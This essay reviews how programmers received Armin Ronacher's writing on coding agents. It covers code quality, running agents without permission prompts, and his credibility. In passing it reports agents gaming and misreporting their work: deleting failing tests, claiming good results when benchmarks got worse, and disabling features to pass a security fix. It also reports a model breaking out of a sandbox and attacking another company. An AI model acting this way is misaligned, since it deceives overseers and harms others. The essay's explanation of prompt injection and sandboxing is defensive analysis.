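# Reception and criticism of Armin Ronacher's writing on agentic coding

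## What Ronacher published in 2025 and how it reached readers

The programmer Armin Ronacher created Flask, a framework for building websites in Python, and Jinja2, a tool for generating web pages from templates. According to the slides for his talk *Agentic Coding* (Ronacher, 2025), he was the first engineer at Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, and worked there for about a decade. He left in 2025 to start his own company (Ronacher, *A Year Of Vibes*, 2025). That June, he began publishing blog posts praising programming with AI agents. Other programmers shared the posts, borrowed from them and argued over them. The arguments were mostly about whether the resulting code was good enough, whether it was safe to give an agent unrestricted access to a computer, and whether Ronacher was a fair and credible source.

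In agentic coding, a programmer gives tasks to a coding agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a command line. The agent edits files, runs commands and checks the results itself. Earlier AI assistants mostly suggested code and left the rest to the programmer. In 2025, Ronacher mainly used Claude Code, a command-line agent from the AI company Anthropic.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced one of Ronacher's own examples in *24 posts tagged “armin-ronacher”*, the page that collects his notes on Ronacher. Ronacher was building a web application that emails new users a link when they register. During development, the application writes that email to a log instead of sending it. An agent testing the registration can therefore open a browser, fill in the form, find the link in the log and follow it to finish signing in without human help.

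### The posts

The first post of the run, *AI Changes Everything*, appeared on 4 June 2025. Ronacher opened it by describing how, within two months, he had gone from spending most of his time in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, to mostly using Claude Code, "almost entirely hands-off". He wrote that he was "not really" programming faster, but he felt that he had gained 30% more time in his day because the machine was doing the work. He alternated between giving it instructions, reading a book and reviewing its changes, and he could be at the playground with his youngest child while it worked.

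These claims are narrower than the title. The 30% is Ronacher's impression, unsupported by a log or comparison, and it doesn't measure speed, since a task might take as long as before but need less of his time. "Hands-off" work also still included reviewing, and he compared his new role to that of an engineering lead with a virtual intern.

In the rest of the post, Ronacher likened AI to the steam engine, wondered what would become of schools, predicted that the jobs of programmers and artists would change but not disappear, and called optimism the more reasonable stance for everyone. He also asked why so many engineers he respected were holding out, and accused many of them of denying what the technology could do. An essay by Thomas Ptacek, "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts", had "really resonated" with him. This was the part readers responded to. Six days later, Ronacher began *GenAI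 Criticism and Moral Quandaries* (2025) by reporting "quite a bit of feedback", particularly the complaint that he was too quick to dismiss criticism.

He had not always been an enthusiast. *Entries tagged "ai"*, the index of his posts on the subject, goes back to a February 2023 post titled "I Think AI Would Kill my Wife", and in the June post he admitted that it had taken him a while to accept how messy agents are. The index lists ten posts between 4 June and 18 August, nearly one a week. The main items of the year were as follows.

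- 4 June, "AI Changes Everything": he now leaves most of the programming to an agent and thinks the world should be optimistic about AI.
- 10 June, "GenAI Criticism and Moral Quandaries": a reply to Glyph Lefkowitz, a well-known Python programmer who had explained why he was largely opting out of AI.
- 12 June, "Agentic Coding Recommendations": practical advice on tools, logs and the choice of programming language, with a strong preference for Go.
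- 21 June, "My First Open Source AI Generated Library": how Claude wrote about 1,100 lines of code and 1,000 lines of tests for reading malformed XML, a text format for structured data.
- Late June, "Agentic Coding: The Future of Software Development with Agents": a 37-minute video talk on his methods, with slides dated 30 June.
- 30 July, "Agentic Coding Things That Didn't Work": a post about techniques that had failed him.
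- 29 September, "90%": AI had written probably more than 90% of the code for one infrastructure component at his new company.
- 22 December, "A Year Of Vibes": a review of the year, including what still bothered him.

In that review Ronacher counted 36 posts for 2025, almost 18% of all his posts on the blog since 2007, though not all of them were about AI. He also mentioned around a hundred conversations with programmers, founders and others. His "growing obsession" with Claude Code had started in April or May, so he had used it intensively for a month or two by the time of the June posts. He wrote that he had little beyond "does not work for me" to support some of his opinions on tools, and that people he knew had come to different ones.

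### Forums and social media

*Agentic Coding Recommendations* (2025) drew at least 196 comments in a thread dated 12 June on Hacker News, a forum where programmers submit, vote on and discuss links. In the top comment, darkxanthos described giving an agent a file with 38 errors from mypy, a program that checks Python code for mismatched types. After a fifteen-minute conversation elsewhere, the commenter returned to a summary of the changes, argued with the agent over one of them, and found that the file passed mypy's checks.

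One commenter replied that they doubted such errors had ever taken much time to fix. Another, diggan, complained that people kept reporting success without giving the model version, the prompt or the code, and BeetleB thought it ridiculous to ask that much of a forum comment. Another commenter, namaria, had watched agents alternate between two broken versions of a program, announcing a solution each time, and suspected the usual hype.

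Some commenters responded to Ronacher's own advice. yuri91 asked whether a new language could ever catch on if agents nudge everyone towards Go and other technologies that are common in their training data. furyofantares thought one could, having seen models write good code for a private framework that was not in their training data. chuckadams attributed Ronacher's ranking of languages to his biases and his particular setup. But long stretches of the thread continued an existing argument about GitHub's Copilot, JetBrains' Junie and other products that commenters were using. Several people also posted more than once, so the 196 comments contain far fewer than 196 opinions on Ronacher.

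The reaction to Ptacek's essay suggests how heated that argument was. Willison (2025) noted on 2 June that it had drawn 695 comments on Hacker News in two hours, which felt to him like some kind of record. Ronacher endorsed the essay two days later, when his audience had just been arguing about it. Compared with 695 comments, 196 looks modest, but the counts are hard to compare because Ptacek's essay was meant to provoke sceptics and the other post gave advice about log files.

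In his post of 18 August, Ronacher argued that agents often do better by writing and running code than by using MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to tools. After six hours the post had 139 points and 95 comments on Hacker News, and only two of the thirty stories on the front page had more comments. The user who submitted it was the_mitsuhiko. Ronacher uses the name "mitsuhiko" online, so he apparently submitted this post himself.

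Counts like these show that a post reached the forum's users and that some of them had something to say. They are poor evidence of approval, since angry threads grow too, and they don't show how many people read a post without responding or what programmers in general believed. The August post's 95 comments were also counted after only six hours, with the discussion still open, so it makes little sense to rank the two posts by these figures.

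There is less evidence of readers finding Ronacher's writing through Lobsters, another link-sharing forum for programmers, but Willison credited a thread there for leading him to "90%" on the day it was published. Ronacher also commented on Lobsters. In a comment that Willison later quoted, he said that he had never enjoyed hitting keys or digging through debug logs, and that he still did the thinking, which he did enjoy.

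The XML library got a harsher reception on the fediverse, the network of social media servers that includes Mastodon. Tim Bray, one of the editors of the original XML specification, told his followers that the models couldn't write legal XML, so Ronacher had a model write a parser that would accept illegal XML. Bray said this had made up his mind about vibe coding, the practice of accepting AI-written code without reading it closely, and proposed to "nuke the site from orbit". Several people joined in. When Ronacher also appeared in the thread, Bray explained that he had been partly joking and that Ronacher had stepped into an old controversy over whether XML parsers should tolerate errors. Some of the hostility was therefore about XML and long predated coding agents. Other replies were serious discussions of the code itself.

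### Simon Willison's links

Readers who never visited a forum could have followed most of this through Willison, who builds a software library for working with language models and keeps a weblog of annotated links. Between 12 June and 30 December 2025, he linked to or quoted Ronacher on AI and programming at least eight times, in several cases on the day a post came out.

| Date (2025) | What Willison passed on | What he picked out |
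|---|---|---|
| 12 June | "Agentic Coding Recommendations" | The good results with Go, and the logging trick that lets an agent finish a registration alone |
| 21 June | The XML library | How much of the work Claude had done, and Willison's own view that the code was good |
| 29 June | The talk | Six tips, among them a single log file for everything and running with full permissions |
| 1 July | Ronacher's remark that he used only one MCP tool, Playwright | Instructions for using Playwright, which controls a web browser, with Claude Code |
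| 20 July | A quotation about new programmers | The appeal to the Python community to welcome people who start out with ChatGPT |
| 29 September | "90%" | The figure, and a faulty piece of AI-written code that only an expert would have caught |
| 23 November | "Agent design is still hard" | Lessons from building agents, with testing as the hardest problem |
| 30 December | The Lobsters comment | "The puzzle is still there. What's gone is the labor." |

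Two more entries from those months mention Ronacher but are not about his views on AI. One is about threads in Python. In the other, Willison tried a new web version of Claude Code by having it measure the speed of Ronacher's template software.

Willison wrote the 1 July entry because he had tried something Ronacher recommended. After the talk, he announced that he would start running Claude Code with full permissions, without having to approve each command, but only inside a container that would limit any damage. In September he wrote that, until then, mostly people selling AI tools had claimed that AI could write 90% of the code, and that the claim was "worth paying attention" to when it came from the creator of Flask. He added that using the tools at this level demanded real expertise.

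Willison's selection was slanted, whether or not he meant it to be. The entries he filed under Ronacher's name in 2025 begin with the practical advice of 12 June and leave out "AI Changes Everything", the reply to Lefkowitz, and the July post on what hadn't worked. Someone who knew Ronacher only through this page would have thought of him as a craftsman with useful tips and a few warnings. They would not have seen him ask what was wrong with the holdouts, which is what some of the critics were answering.

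Others then shared shorter versions of the material. *Agentic Coding*, a post on a personal weblog, consists almost entirely of six tips copied from Willison's notes on the talk, plus a link to the 12 June post. Another blogger wrote up the video of the talk directly, under the heading *Talk*, and introduced Ronacher first as the creator of Flask. In October the website Conffab reposted the opening of *90%* (2025) with a picture of Ronacher and his sentence about AI writing 90% of the code he was in charge of. The picture left out his qualifications, but the text underneath kept them. He had written "probably", was describing one infrastructure component, and wasn't trying to convince anyone.

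The links continued into 2026, by which time the mood of Ronacher's writing had shifted somewhat. In May Willison quoted him complaining about bug reports for Pi, an open-source coding agent Ronacher was working on. People would notice a real problem, have an AI rewrite their description of it, and send in confident guesses about the cause. Ronacher wanted the command they had run, what they had expected, what happened instead, and the exact error. In July Willison passed on Ronacher's finding that newer Claude models were worse than older ones at using Pi's file-editing tool, because they added nonexistent fields to the request.

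## Is the code good enough to maintain?

Programmers call code maintainable when someone can still read, correct and extend it months later. Ronacher's post of 12 June was largely advice on getting an agent to write such code. Most of it was about the code and tools the agent works with, and little was about how to word prompts.

An agent may edit, run and check its code many times in one task, so Ronacher wanted each pass to be quick and the result hard to misread. He could tolerate a tool that crashed but not one that hung, and he wanted misuse to produce an error that explained the mistake. For example, his agents sometimes started a development server that was already running, which left two copies on the same port. He changed the start command so that a second attempt failed with the message "services already running". In the session he reproduced, the agent hit this error, read the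 log file and found the running server's address there.

He preferred Go for similar reasons. Its test command is simple and skips tests whose code hasn't changed. The language and its libraries also change slowly, so an agent is less likely to write outdated code. He had more trouble with Python. Pytest, a popular testing tool, supplies values to a test by matching the names of its arguments, and agents often got hidden connections like this wrong. Python programs can also be slow to start, which adds up when an agent starts many of them.

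Ronacher's rule for code was to have the agent do the dumbest thing that would work. He wanted plain functions with long, descriptive names, and database queries written in plain SQL rather than generated by a library. He also wanted permission checks next to the code they protected, because he expected an agent adding a new page to leave them out if they were in another file.

Several commenters in the *Agentic Coding Recommendations* thread saw Ronacher's advice as simply good engineering. One recalled the worry that code would turn into mud that only an AI could understand, and thought the opposite was happening. The commenter argued that whether code was well organised used to be a matter of opinion, but now you could measure how much better Claude did on one codebase than on another. Another had just written an instruction file for an agent and realised it was the introduction they should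 already have written for new colleagues. Ronacher made much the same argument in a post on 17 June, where he proposed using agents to test whether a library is pleasant to work with. He wrote that if an agent struggles, so does a human. He said the needs of agents and humans matched at the time, but left open whether they would continue to.

One commenter in the thread was not reassured, pointing out that agents make it painless to produce boilerplate (long stretches of repetitive code) and asking, "If the pain goes away, why fix it?" Another replied that, less than an hour earlier, they had reviewed some boilerplate from an agent, asked the agent to propose a reorganisation, adjusted the plan and let the agent carry it out.

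Agents may well do better in clear code, but the supporters' argument doesn't show that they leave code clear after changing it. Someone has to examine the code they write to establish that.

### A small library as a test case

People could inspect the code of Ronacher's XML library, sloppy-xml-py. Claude wrote the parser and its tests, set up the package for publication, and reorganised the code several times at Ronacher's request. He found the result good enough for his immediate purpose, but asked readers to treat it as a curious side project that showed what was possible more than what was advisable.

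Willison went further and concluded that the code was good. By his criteria, good code solves a defined problem well enough that he isn't tempted to solve it another way. It has few dependencies, is easy to understand, install and change, and comes with tests that prove it does its job and with documentation. Willison thought the library met all these criteria, and he credited Ronacher as an expert who had stayed in control throughout.

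These criteria are sensible, and most can be checked by reading the code, but ease of change is harder to judge on the day of publication. The library was also a very favourable case, with a narrow job, no older code to fit into, and code short enough for one person to read in a sitting. A commenter in the 12 June thread had already suggested that the type of project might explain why people's experiences differed so much. The commenter said people starting new projects were "having a blast", at least until the project grew, while those working on existing code, including the commenter, were getting little out of it.

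### What had gone wrong for the sceptics

Several commenters told stories like namaria's, in which an agent kept switching between two broken versions of a program. One commenter had let agents work on a couple of side projects without worrying about structure. Once the projects passed a certain size, a change would break something elsewhere and the repair would cause a new problem. The agent would then undo part of its work, delete the failing tests and keep a broken version of the repair.

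Another commenter asked Claude Code to do a fairly big reorganisation of a Rust program, and had it write a full plan and a set of speed measurements first. Claude Code carried out about half of the plan and reported that the results looked good, although every measurement had got worse. A third case involved reading a stored value in WordPress. Claude Code's solution was a plugin that would copy the value somewhere else every five minutes and read the copy. The commenter gave up and wrote the code by hand in two minutes.

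The owner of the side projects wasn't opposed to agents, and fixed the problem by telling the agent to rethink the structure before changing anything else. But this took someone who could see that the structure was at fault.

Defenders of agents generally said that users are supposed to give this kind of guidance. One asked a critic whether they gave the agent a style guide, agreed on a design beforehand and reviewed the code afterwards. The critic replied that with all that work they "could just build the damn thing myself". The defender then asked whether they would skip those steps with a junior programmer. The critic said no, but argued that a junior eventually learns to do without them and that helping a person grow is worth the trouble, whereas an agent that needs as much attention and never grows is just a bad tool.

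I think this is the best objection in the thread, because the commenter accepts Ronacher's description of his new job as leading a virtual intern and asks what the lead gains from it.

Corrections can accumulate outside the model, which is a partial answer. A team can add them to the agent's instruction file, and one commenter who had followed changes to Claude Code's built-in prompts reported that more and more engineering habits were appearing in them.

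Another commenter had watched a recording of Ronacher working on an open-source project with Claude. They had been asking AI's promoters for this kind of demonstration, by a respected engineer with "no wizard behind the curtain", but it left them unimpressed. In their view, Claude took longer and made a bad plan, which a person who already understood the problem perfectly then had to fix.

### Ronacher's growing doubts

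Ronacher soon described failures of his own in a post of 30 July, which was mostly about automations he had built around Claude Code and abandoned. A stored prompt for fixing bugs did no better than giving the agent a link to the bug report and discussing it. Another prompt had the agent write all the tests at the end of a job, but this wasn't consistently better than letting it write them along the way, and he wasn't satisfied with the tests in either case. Running several agents in parallel created chaos when some changed files that others were reading.

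He also noticed that the more he automated, the easier it became to stop thinking, and that over time he tended to overestimate what the agent could do. Reviewing the code later was still possible, but harder. Before keeping an automation, he now had the agent do the same task three times and asked himself whether he would accept the results.

In "90%", the September post about his new company's infrastructure component, Ronacher made his largest claim for agents and also warned bluntly about their code. Two notes on one reader's blog quote different sides of the post. *90/10 rule on AI code* reproduces his description of a tidy codebase, with no stray files or duplicate implementations, in which he pays close attention to architecture and database access. *real take on the 90% AI coding hype* reproduces his complaint about "how bad the code from these agents can be if you're not careful".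 He wrote that agents rebuild things that already exist and add abstractions that don't suit the size of the problem. The passages are compatible, since Ronacher kept the codebase tidy by refusing to sign off on anything else.

Ronacher's example was a rate limiter, a component that stops clients from sending a server too many requests. The agent's version worked, but it stored its data poorly and had no jitter, a small random variation in how long clients wait before trying again. Without jitter, clients that hit the limit can all return at once and overload the server again. A simple test with one client wouldn't reveal this. Ronacher considered the flaws dangerous for someone who doesn't know rate limiters, though easy to fix for someone who does.

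A commenter in June had given a smaller example of the same thing. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, how to get a particular character from a piece of text in Go. Its answer works for unaccented English letters but fails for many other characters, and a programmer would notice the problem only if they already knew about it.

By December Ronacher wrote that he hadn't managed to "give in to the machine" and still reviewed a lot of code. He had seen people stop reviewing and be quite successful, and he didn't yet know what to make of it. But he called it an insult to anyone who didn't work that way when such people sent unreviewed code to open-source projects. He also wanted to see the prompts behind a change, because he could no longer learn enough from the finished code to review it properly.

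### The cost to other people

Most open-source projects accept changes through pull requests, proposed edits that a maintainer reads and then merges or rejects. Ronacher (2026) wrote in *Agent Psychosis* that agents had disrupted this process, because a contributor could produce a pull request with a minute of prompting, while a maintainer might need an hour to review it. Careful and careless contributions looked alike at first. When he rejected a pull request, the contributor was often sincerely confused, having only wanted to help.

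Ronacher also criticized his own work. He admitted to having sent "vibeslop" to other people's projects, and said that after discovering Claude he had spent two months building tools, many of which he hardly used. His harshest example was Beads, a task tracker for agents by the programmer Steve Yegge, which had reached 240,000 lines of code. Ronacher called the quality of that code abysmal. He contrasted it with his own port of MiniJinja, a template library, to Go, which had taken only 2.2 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. He thought that agents left to run without supervision used far more.

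A month later, in *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher (2026) argued that reviewing had replaced writing as the slow part of programming. OpenClaw, an open-source project, had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting. He worried more about the growing number of people who told him they no longer knew what was in their own codebases. In a talk later that year, *The Friction Is Your Judgment*, Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro (2026) recommended fairly conventional remedies: explicit boundaries within the code, automatic checks, and human review focused on the places where speed creates risk.

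Bug reports had the same problem. In the complaint about Pi that Willison (2026) quoted in May, Ronacher objected to the guesses about causes in AI-written reports, and also to their proposed fixes, examples that only looked minimal, and comparisons with the wrong part of the code. All this made extra work for him, because he had to work out what the person had actually seen.

### Thirty-five hours with GPT-6 Astra

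In September 2026 Ronacher did the opposite of what he had advised. *Astra for Coding* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how he gave OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra a single large task and left it alone over a weekend. It was to build a version of Python with virtual threads, which run many activities at once with little overhead, and with different rules about where a variable can be used. Astra could organise the work however it liked, keep its own notes and start other agents.

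He stopped it after 35 hours. It had made 79 commits, or saved sets of changes, and added a net 75,000 lines of code. Ronacher's post gives two figures for the tokens used, about 4 billion near the start and about 1 billion further down, where he put the cost at roughly $1,200. He wrote that the experiment had "delivered absolutely nothing of value" and hadn't even taught him how to run a better one.

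The code he published shows what he meant. One function chooses among about seventy operations by number, with no indication of what each number means. Elsewhere, the program stores functions in a list and calls them by position, so number 6 registers one kind of task and number 8 registers another. The labels in Astra's task list began with 1, 2 and 3 and eventually reached "8b2c2b2b checkpoint1".

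Ronacher suspected that the model's training led it to write cramped code. Rewarding a model for finishing long tasks with few tokens would encourage such code, and there may be no penalty for making it unreadable. He found that two of Astra's tests took 10% fewer tokens in their cramped form than after normal formatting. That fits his explanation but doesn't prove it, since he couldn't see how OpenAI trained the model.

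It was also a single run with a prompt that he called stupid. He had tried similar experiments with earlier models, which usually stopped sooner and left something imperfect but digestible, and he had also seen Astra's habits in his ordinary work. The result is little evidence of what Astra can do under close supervision. But it changed how he saw his June 2025 argument that agents and humans need the same things from code. He now wrote that code he judged bad as a human might be good for a codebase that only agents would ever read.

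### Which objections have lasted

Many of the complaints from June 2025 were about what the models of the time could do, and those now seem outdated. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how he moved about 535,000 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Willison (2026) noted a cost of around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents can't finish a large job in existing code. But a port has an advantage that Ronacher's Python experiment lacked, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

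Speed is a separate question from maintainability. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised study of 16 experienced open-source developers. They took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, though the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. METR thought it probably understated the benefit because developers were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. People sometimes cite the first result against enthusiasts, but Ronacher had said from the start that he wasn't really programming faster.

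The objections about review and understanding have held up better, and Ronacher later made them himself. He and the sceptics still disagreed about whether reviewing the code was worth it. One commenter said in June that they would rather write the code themselves than have to review all of it. Ronacher's best reply is in "90%", where the time he saved came before the review, in working out what to build. He reported that some things that used to take him a day or two to figure out now took 10 to 15 minutes, because he could have the agent build one or two versions and try them.

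People who hardly review the code at all are a problem for both sides. Willison (2026) wrote in October about a team that was making a game this way, with agents working largely on their own. It seemed to be going surprisingly well, which the team credited to Anthropic's Claude Fable models. When the team had GPT-6 Astra fix the problems from a security review, everything stopped working because it had secured the insecure features by switching them off. Willison had trouble imagining the same approach for software where mistakes would matter more.

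## Is it safe to let the agent run without asking?

Reviewing an agent's code can't prevent damage the agent does while it is working. The agent usually has the same access to the computer as its user, so it can delete files, install software and send data over the internet. Many agents therefore show a permission prompt, which pauses the work until the user allows or refuses the next command. According to Cortex's *Sandboxing AI agents*, a 2026 article on a software company's engineering blog, these prompts can cover a single command or a whole class of commands.

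Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a website's contact form has stopped sending email. The agent reads the code, submits the form a few times, looks up an error message on the web and tries a repair. If the agent has to ask permission, the programmer may need to approve each new kind of step, and the work stops whenever they are away. With full permissions, the agent keeps working, but nobody checks its commands before they run.

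Two main things can then go wrong. One is that the agent makes a destructive mistake, such as deleting a folder of real customer messages because it took them for old test data. The other is prompt injection, where the help page that the agent finds might contain text telling agents to send private files to a stranger. The model receives both the programmer's request and the web page as text, and can't reliably tell which to obey. Cortex thought recent models made outright blunders less often, but that outsiders could still influence an agent through prompt injection.

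Prompts only help if the user reads them and understands the command. Ronacher and Mario Zechner work together on Pi, a coding agent that doesn't ask for permission. In Syntax's *Pi*, a podcast interview with both of them, one called Claude Code's permission prompts a "big charade" because most people don't really use them. That impression of other users' habits is a good reason not to rely on prompts for everyone's safety, but a careful user might still catch the deletion of those customer messages.

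### What a container protects

A container is an isolated environment on the same machine, with its own files. The programmer chooses which folders the agent can see. In the example, the agent can see the website's code but not family photos or other projects. *Building Secure Environments for CLI Code Agents*, a PyCon DE talk, describes VibePod, a tool that works this way. It shares selected project folders with the agent and blocks access to the user's home directory. A bad command can still ruin files in the shared folders, so the programmer needs a copy of them somewhere else.

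A container shares the core of the host's operating system, while a virtual machine runs its own. Shayon (2026) warned in *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* that people call both "isolated" although their boundaries and failures differ. The programmer Lynagh wanted to let agents run without asking permission but keep control of what they could see, and spent several weekends building a tool that quickly starts a virtual machine on a Mac.

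Neither kind of isolation is enough if the agent's work requires access to something valuable. To test the contact form, the agent needs the email service's password and an internet connection. If a malicious page misleads the agent, the agent can send out that password without leaving the container. The PyCon DE speaker used the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, an outside connection and untrusted material to read.

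Ronacher's company, Earendil Works, has since built a sandbox called Gondolin for this problem. The *Gondolin Documentation* states that "Sandboxing the compute isn't enough" and that users also need to control the network and protect their secrets. A programmer lists the addresses that the agent may contact and ties each secret to particular addresses, so the email password could go only to the email service. An agent allowed to use the email service could still send customers something it shouldn't.

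Tighter limits also make agents less useful. In the Syntax interview, one guest described a Google design in which one model decides what to do and another reads the outside data, so that a malicious document can't change the decision. He thought this was useless for coding agents and compared their work to reading a choose-your-own-adventure book, where nobody can make progress without acting on the text. An agent fixing the contact form likewise reads the help page to find out what to do next.

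### What Ronacher recommended

In the 12 June post, Ronacher (2025) wrote that he disabled all permission checks. Anthropic had included the word "dangerously" in the option's name, and Ronacher shortened the command to "claude-yolo". He acknowledged that readers might call this irresponsible and that there were "definitely risks". He wrote that they could manage those risks by moving their development environment into Docker, a program for running containers. But he added that running the agent this way worked "surprisingly well" without Docker if you could watch it a bit, and that other people's results might differ.

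He did expect agents to make mistakes. In the same post, he advised protecting tools against an "LLM chaos monkey" that uses them completely wrong. But he didn't mention prompt injection or discuss which passwords an agent should be able to access. He mentioned container-use, a tool that has agents run their experiments in Docker, only as a way to run several agents at once.

Watching the agent is a much weaker precaution than running it in a container. An observer can stop an agent that is spending ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone reacts. Ronacher himself rarely interrupted the agent, and he might be at the playground while it worked.

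Newer models have made it harder to follow what an agent is doing. Ronacher (2026) complained that GPT-6 Astra often edited files through dense scraps of Python instead of the editing tool, and wished "good luck" to anyone trying to keep up. In one case on his Windows machine, it used Python to run Node.js, which then ran PowerShell. A permission prompt showing that command wouldn't have helped most users either.

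In the late June talk, Ronacher went further and said that running the agent with full permissions greatly increased productivity. This is plausible, since an agent that never stops to ask can work while its user does something else, but it was his impression and he had no measurements. He also had Claude Code operate a browser that was already signed in, and use GitHub's command-line tool to investigate failures in his automated builds and tests.

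An agent with access to a signed-in browser can act as the user on any site where the browser is logged in, so an attacker who misleads the agent does not need to steal a password. Putting the code in a container does not prevent this if the agent can still use the browser.

### How readers responded

Willison picked up a "bunch of useful tips" from the talk, but wrote that he hadn't been "brave enough" to use full permissions. He planned to try them only inside a container, a precaution Ronacher had treated as optional, so that "nothing too bad can happen". A container makes serious damage to the laptop much less likely, but the agent could still do harm through any accounts it can use from inside the container.

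Willison's later habits were less strict than this plan. When he tried a feature for controlling Claude Code remotely, he passed it the same option, but it seemed to have no effect and he had to approve every new action. He was using the agent to play songs in the Music app on his Mac, apparently without a container. But he also kept working on isolation, and in 2026 he helped release three sandbox servers for a design that keeps the agent outside the sandbox and runs the code it executes inside. He wanted people to be able to try models on their own machines without worrying about a mistake or a prompt injection attack.

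In the Hacker News thread on the 12 June post, commenters wrote far more about code quality, programming languages and prices than about permissions. The most practical replies came from two people with a stake in container-use. One, who worked with its developers, recommended putting the agent in a container if you find yourself watching it in case it changes something you didn't ask for, but admitted that the product was still at an early stage. The other had started three agents on the same Flask project with the same prompt, each working away from the original files, then merged the version they liked and threw out the others. This commenter had also worked out how to restrict the agent to the container's tools. That restriction is important because an agent that keeps its ordinary command line can run things outside the container.

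Another commenter made a good case for unattended work without mentioning containers. Their agents worked on bug reports around the clock, and a new pull request was waiting every morning. The commenter attributed this to a complex workflow that included many checks before the agent wrote any code. But rejecting a bad pull request in the morning wouldn't undo anything else the agent did overnight, such as sending data to another computer.

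On the other side, the commenter whose agent had produced the roundabout WordPress plugin also reported that Claude Code did "very odd things" with secrets, but didn't say what they were, so it's hard to tell whether anything was exposed. After letting it manage servers, they concluded that ordinary scripts were better. Even someone who got "a ton of value" out of Claude Code said that running it without permission prompts tends to go badly, especially for people who haven't learned which tasks need supervision.

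Another exchange counts against watching the agent as a safeguard. When one person asked whether people were even reviewing the code, another replied that they weren't because it was boring, which was also why airlines don't have pilots just watch a plane on full autopilot. The commenter meant finished code, but watching a stream of commands is no more interesting. Hardly anyone in the thread mentioned prompt injection, the danger that a user's skill does least to remove.

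### The 2023 warning

Ronacher was once much more cautious. In *I Think AI Would Kill my Wife* (2023), he recalled joking that someone should give ChatGPT a command line and let it run a company's servers. He wrote that "clearly you would not want to" do that. He expected that if a database was running out of disk space, a model that noticed would probably delete data at random to free some.

The title came from a thought experiment. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently told a reporter that it loved him, and Ronacher imagined it in control of a gun pointed at the user's wife. He thought the chance of it firing was "not that small". Whether or not the model had real emotions, he thought text that imitates human behaviour could do damage once someone connected it to the world. Even letting the model send requests over the internet worried him. He concluded that people should be more careful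 about which "hammers" they gave the model.

In a later talk, "Me and the Machine", Ronacher quoted this warning and said he had given the agent command-line (shell) access anyway and that "it worked".

This answers part of the warning. In 2023 he wrote that a model operating a service "can only fail" because it lacked the necessary context. If that had been true of coding agents in 2025, he would have noticed within days. The models had improved, and mistakes on a programmer's own computer also do less harm than mistakes on a company's live servers.

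Ronacher's months of use are good evidence that accidents weren't common in his work, but weak evidence about much rarer failures. Suppose someone gives an agent 1,000 separate tasks and nothing goes wrong. If the true accident rate were 3 in 1,000, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no accidents, so the clean record can't rule out that rate. That may be fine if an accident wastes an afternoon, but it's too risky if an accident exposes a customer database.

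Experience is an even poorer guide to prompt injection, because the risk depends on what attackers choose to do. An agent can read harmless pages for a year and then meet a malicious one. A stolen password may also leave no sign, so the user would wrongly count the task as a success. In the Syntax interview, one guest said that better models make each attack harder, so an attacker might need 500 attempts instead of 50. But the extra attempts may be worth it if a single success gives the attacker lasting access. One of the two guests thought he could probably run an agent safely with some loss of usefulness, while the other said he would never claim this while prompt injection remained unsolved.

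### "P(doom)" and the large labs

Ronacher returned to the dangers of agents on 12 September 2026 in "P(doom)", a post named after the slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. He was responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that called for slowing the development of the most advanced models. Ronacher agreed with all of Amodei's observations and largely shared his concerns, but still felt strongly opposed to the essay. By then, agents had attacked other organisations' computers. Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) had described how a model in a security test broke out of OpenAI's sandbox in July.

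Ronacher found it "preposterous" that OpenAI's agents were committing "actual crimes" and everyone shrugged it off. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic ran agents at such a scale that they could be completely unaware of what their systems were doing. He didn't expect human extinction, but he thought self-improving AI systems could do massive damage. As remedies, he wanted models that anyone could download and run, and rules requiring the labs to give something back for the public data they had trained on.

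The post doesn't revise his advice to individual programmers or mention permission prompts or containers. Someone could consistently hold a lab responsible for thousands of poorly supervised agents while letting a single agent run freely on their own project. But Ronacher was also angry about the strain on GitHub and on the package libraries PyPI and RubyGems, which he regarded as part of the open-source commons. Programmers' own agents can reach those services too. If someone who maintains a popular package runs an agent with full permissions and a signed-in browser, a successful prompt injection could harm everyone who installs the package. Ronacher didn't make that connection, and the titles of his posts over the next seven weeks, on subjects such as AI-text detection, Rust and voice cloning, don't suggest that he made it later (Ronacher, 2026).

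## Was Ronacher a fair and credible witness?

Readers could inspect some of Ronacher's code and watch a few recordings of him at work. They had to take his word for the rest, including his report that running an agent with full permissions had gone well. Some trusted him because of Flask and his other open-source projects. Others thought he had stopped listening to people who disagreed with him. He also later gained a financial interest in the field.

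### The charge that he brushed critics aside

In his 4 June post, Ronacher called many technologists dismissive but didn't discuss any of their reasons. Near the end, he treated disagreement as an emotional reaction, writing that he understood the temptation to be cynical or fearful.

The essay he recommended, *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (Ptacek, 2025), did discuss reasons, going through the common objections to programming with AI one at a time. Ptacek thought many sceptics were still judging the older practice of pasting code from ChatGPT into an editor. He argued that when a model calls a function that doesn't exist, an agent gets an error and tries again. He answered the objection about bad code by saying that programmers had always been responsible for what they merged and should read it. He enjoyed woodworking but would buy a table if he needed one for his office, and he thought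 a professional programmer's job was to solve problems, however much they enjoyed the craft.

Ptacek conceded more than his title suggests. He was inclined to believe the sceptics in art, music and writing. He thought AI might displace many programmers, and called it bad strategy for executives to force AI on their staff. But he also wrote that talented people were, "out of spite", doing work that models did better. He told programmers worried about plagiarism, in much cruder words, to drop the subject, because their profession had always held intellectual property in contempt. That argument fails against a programmer who has always respected other people's licences.

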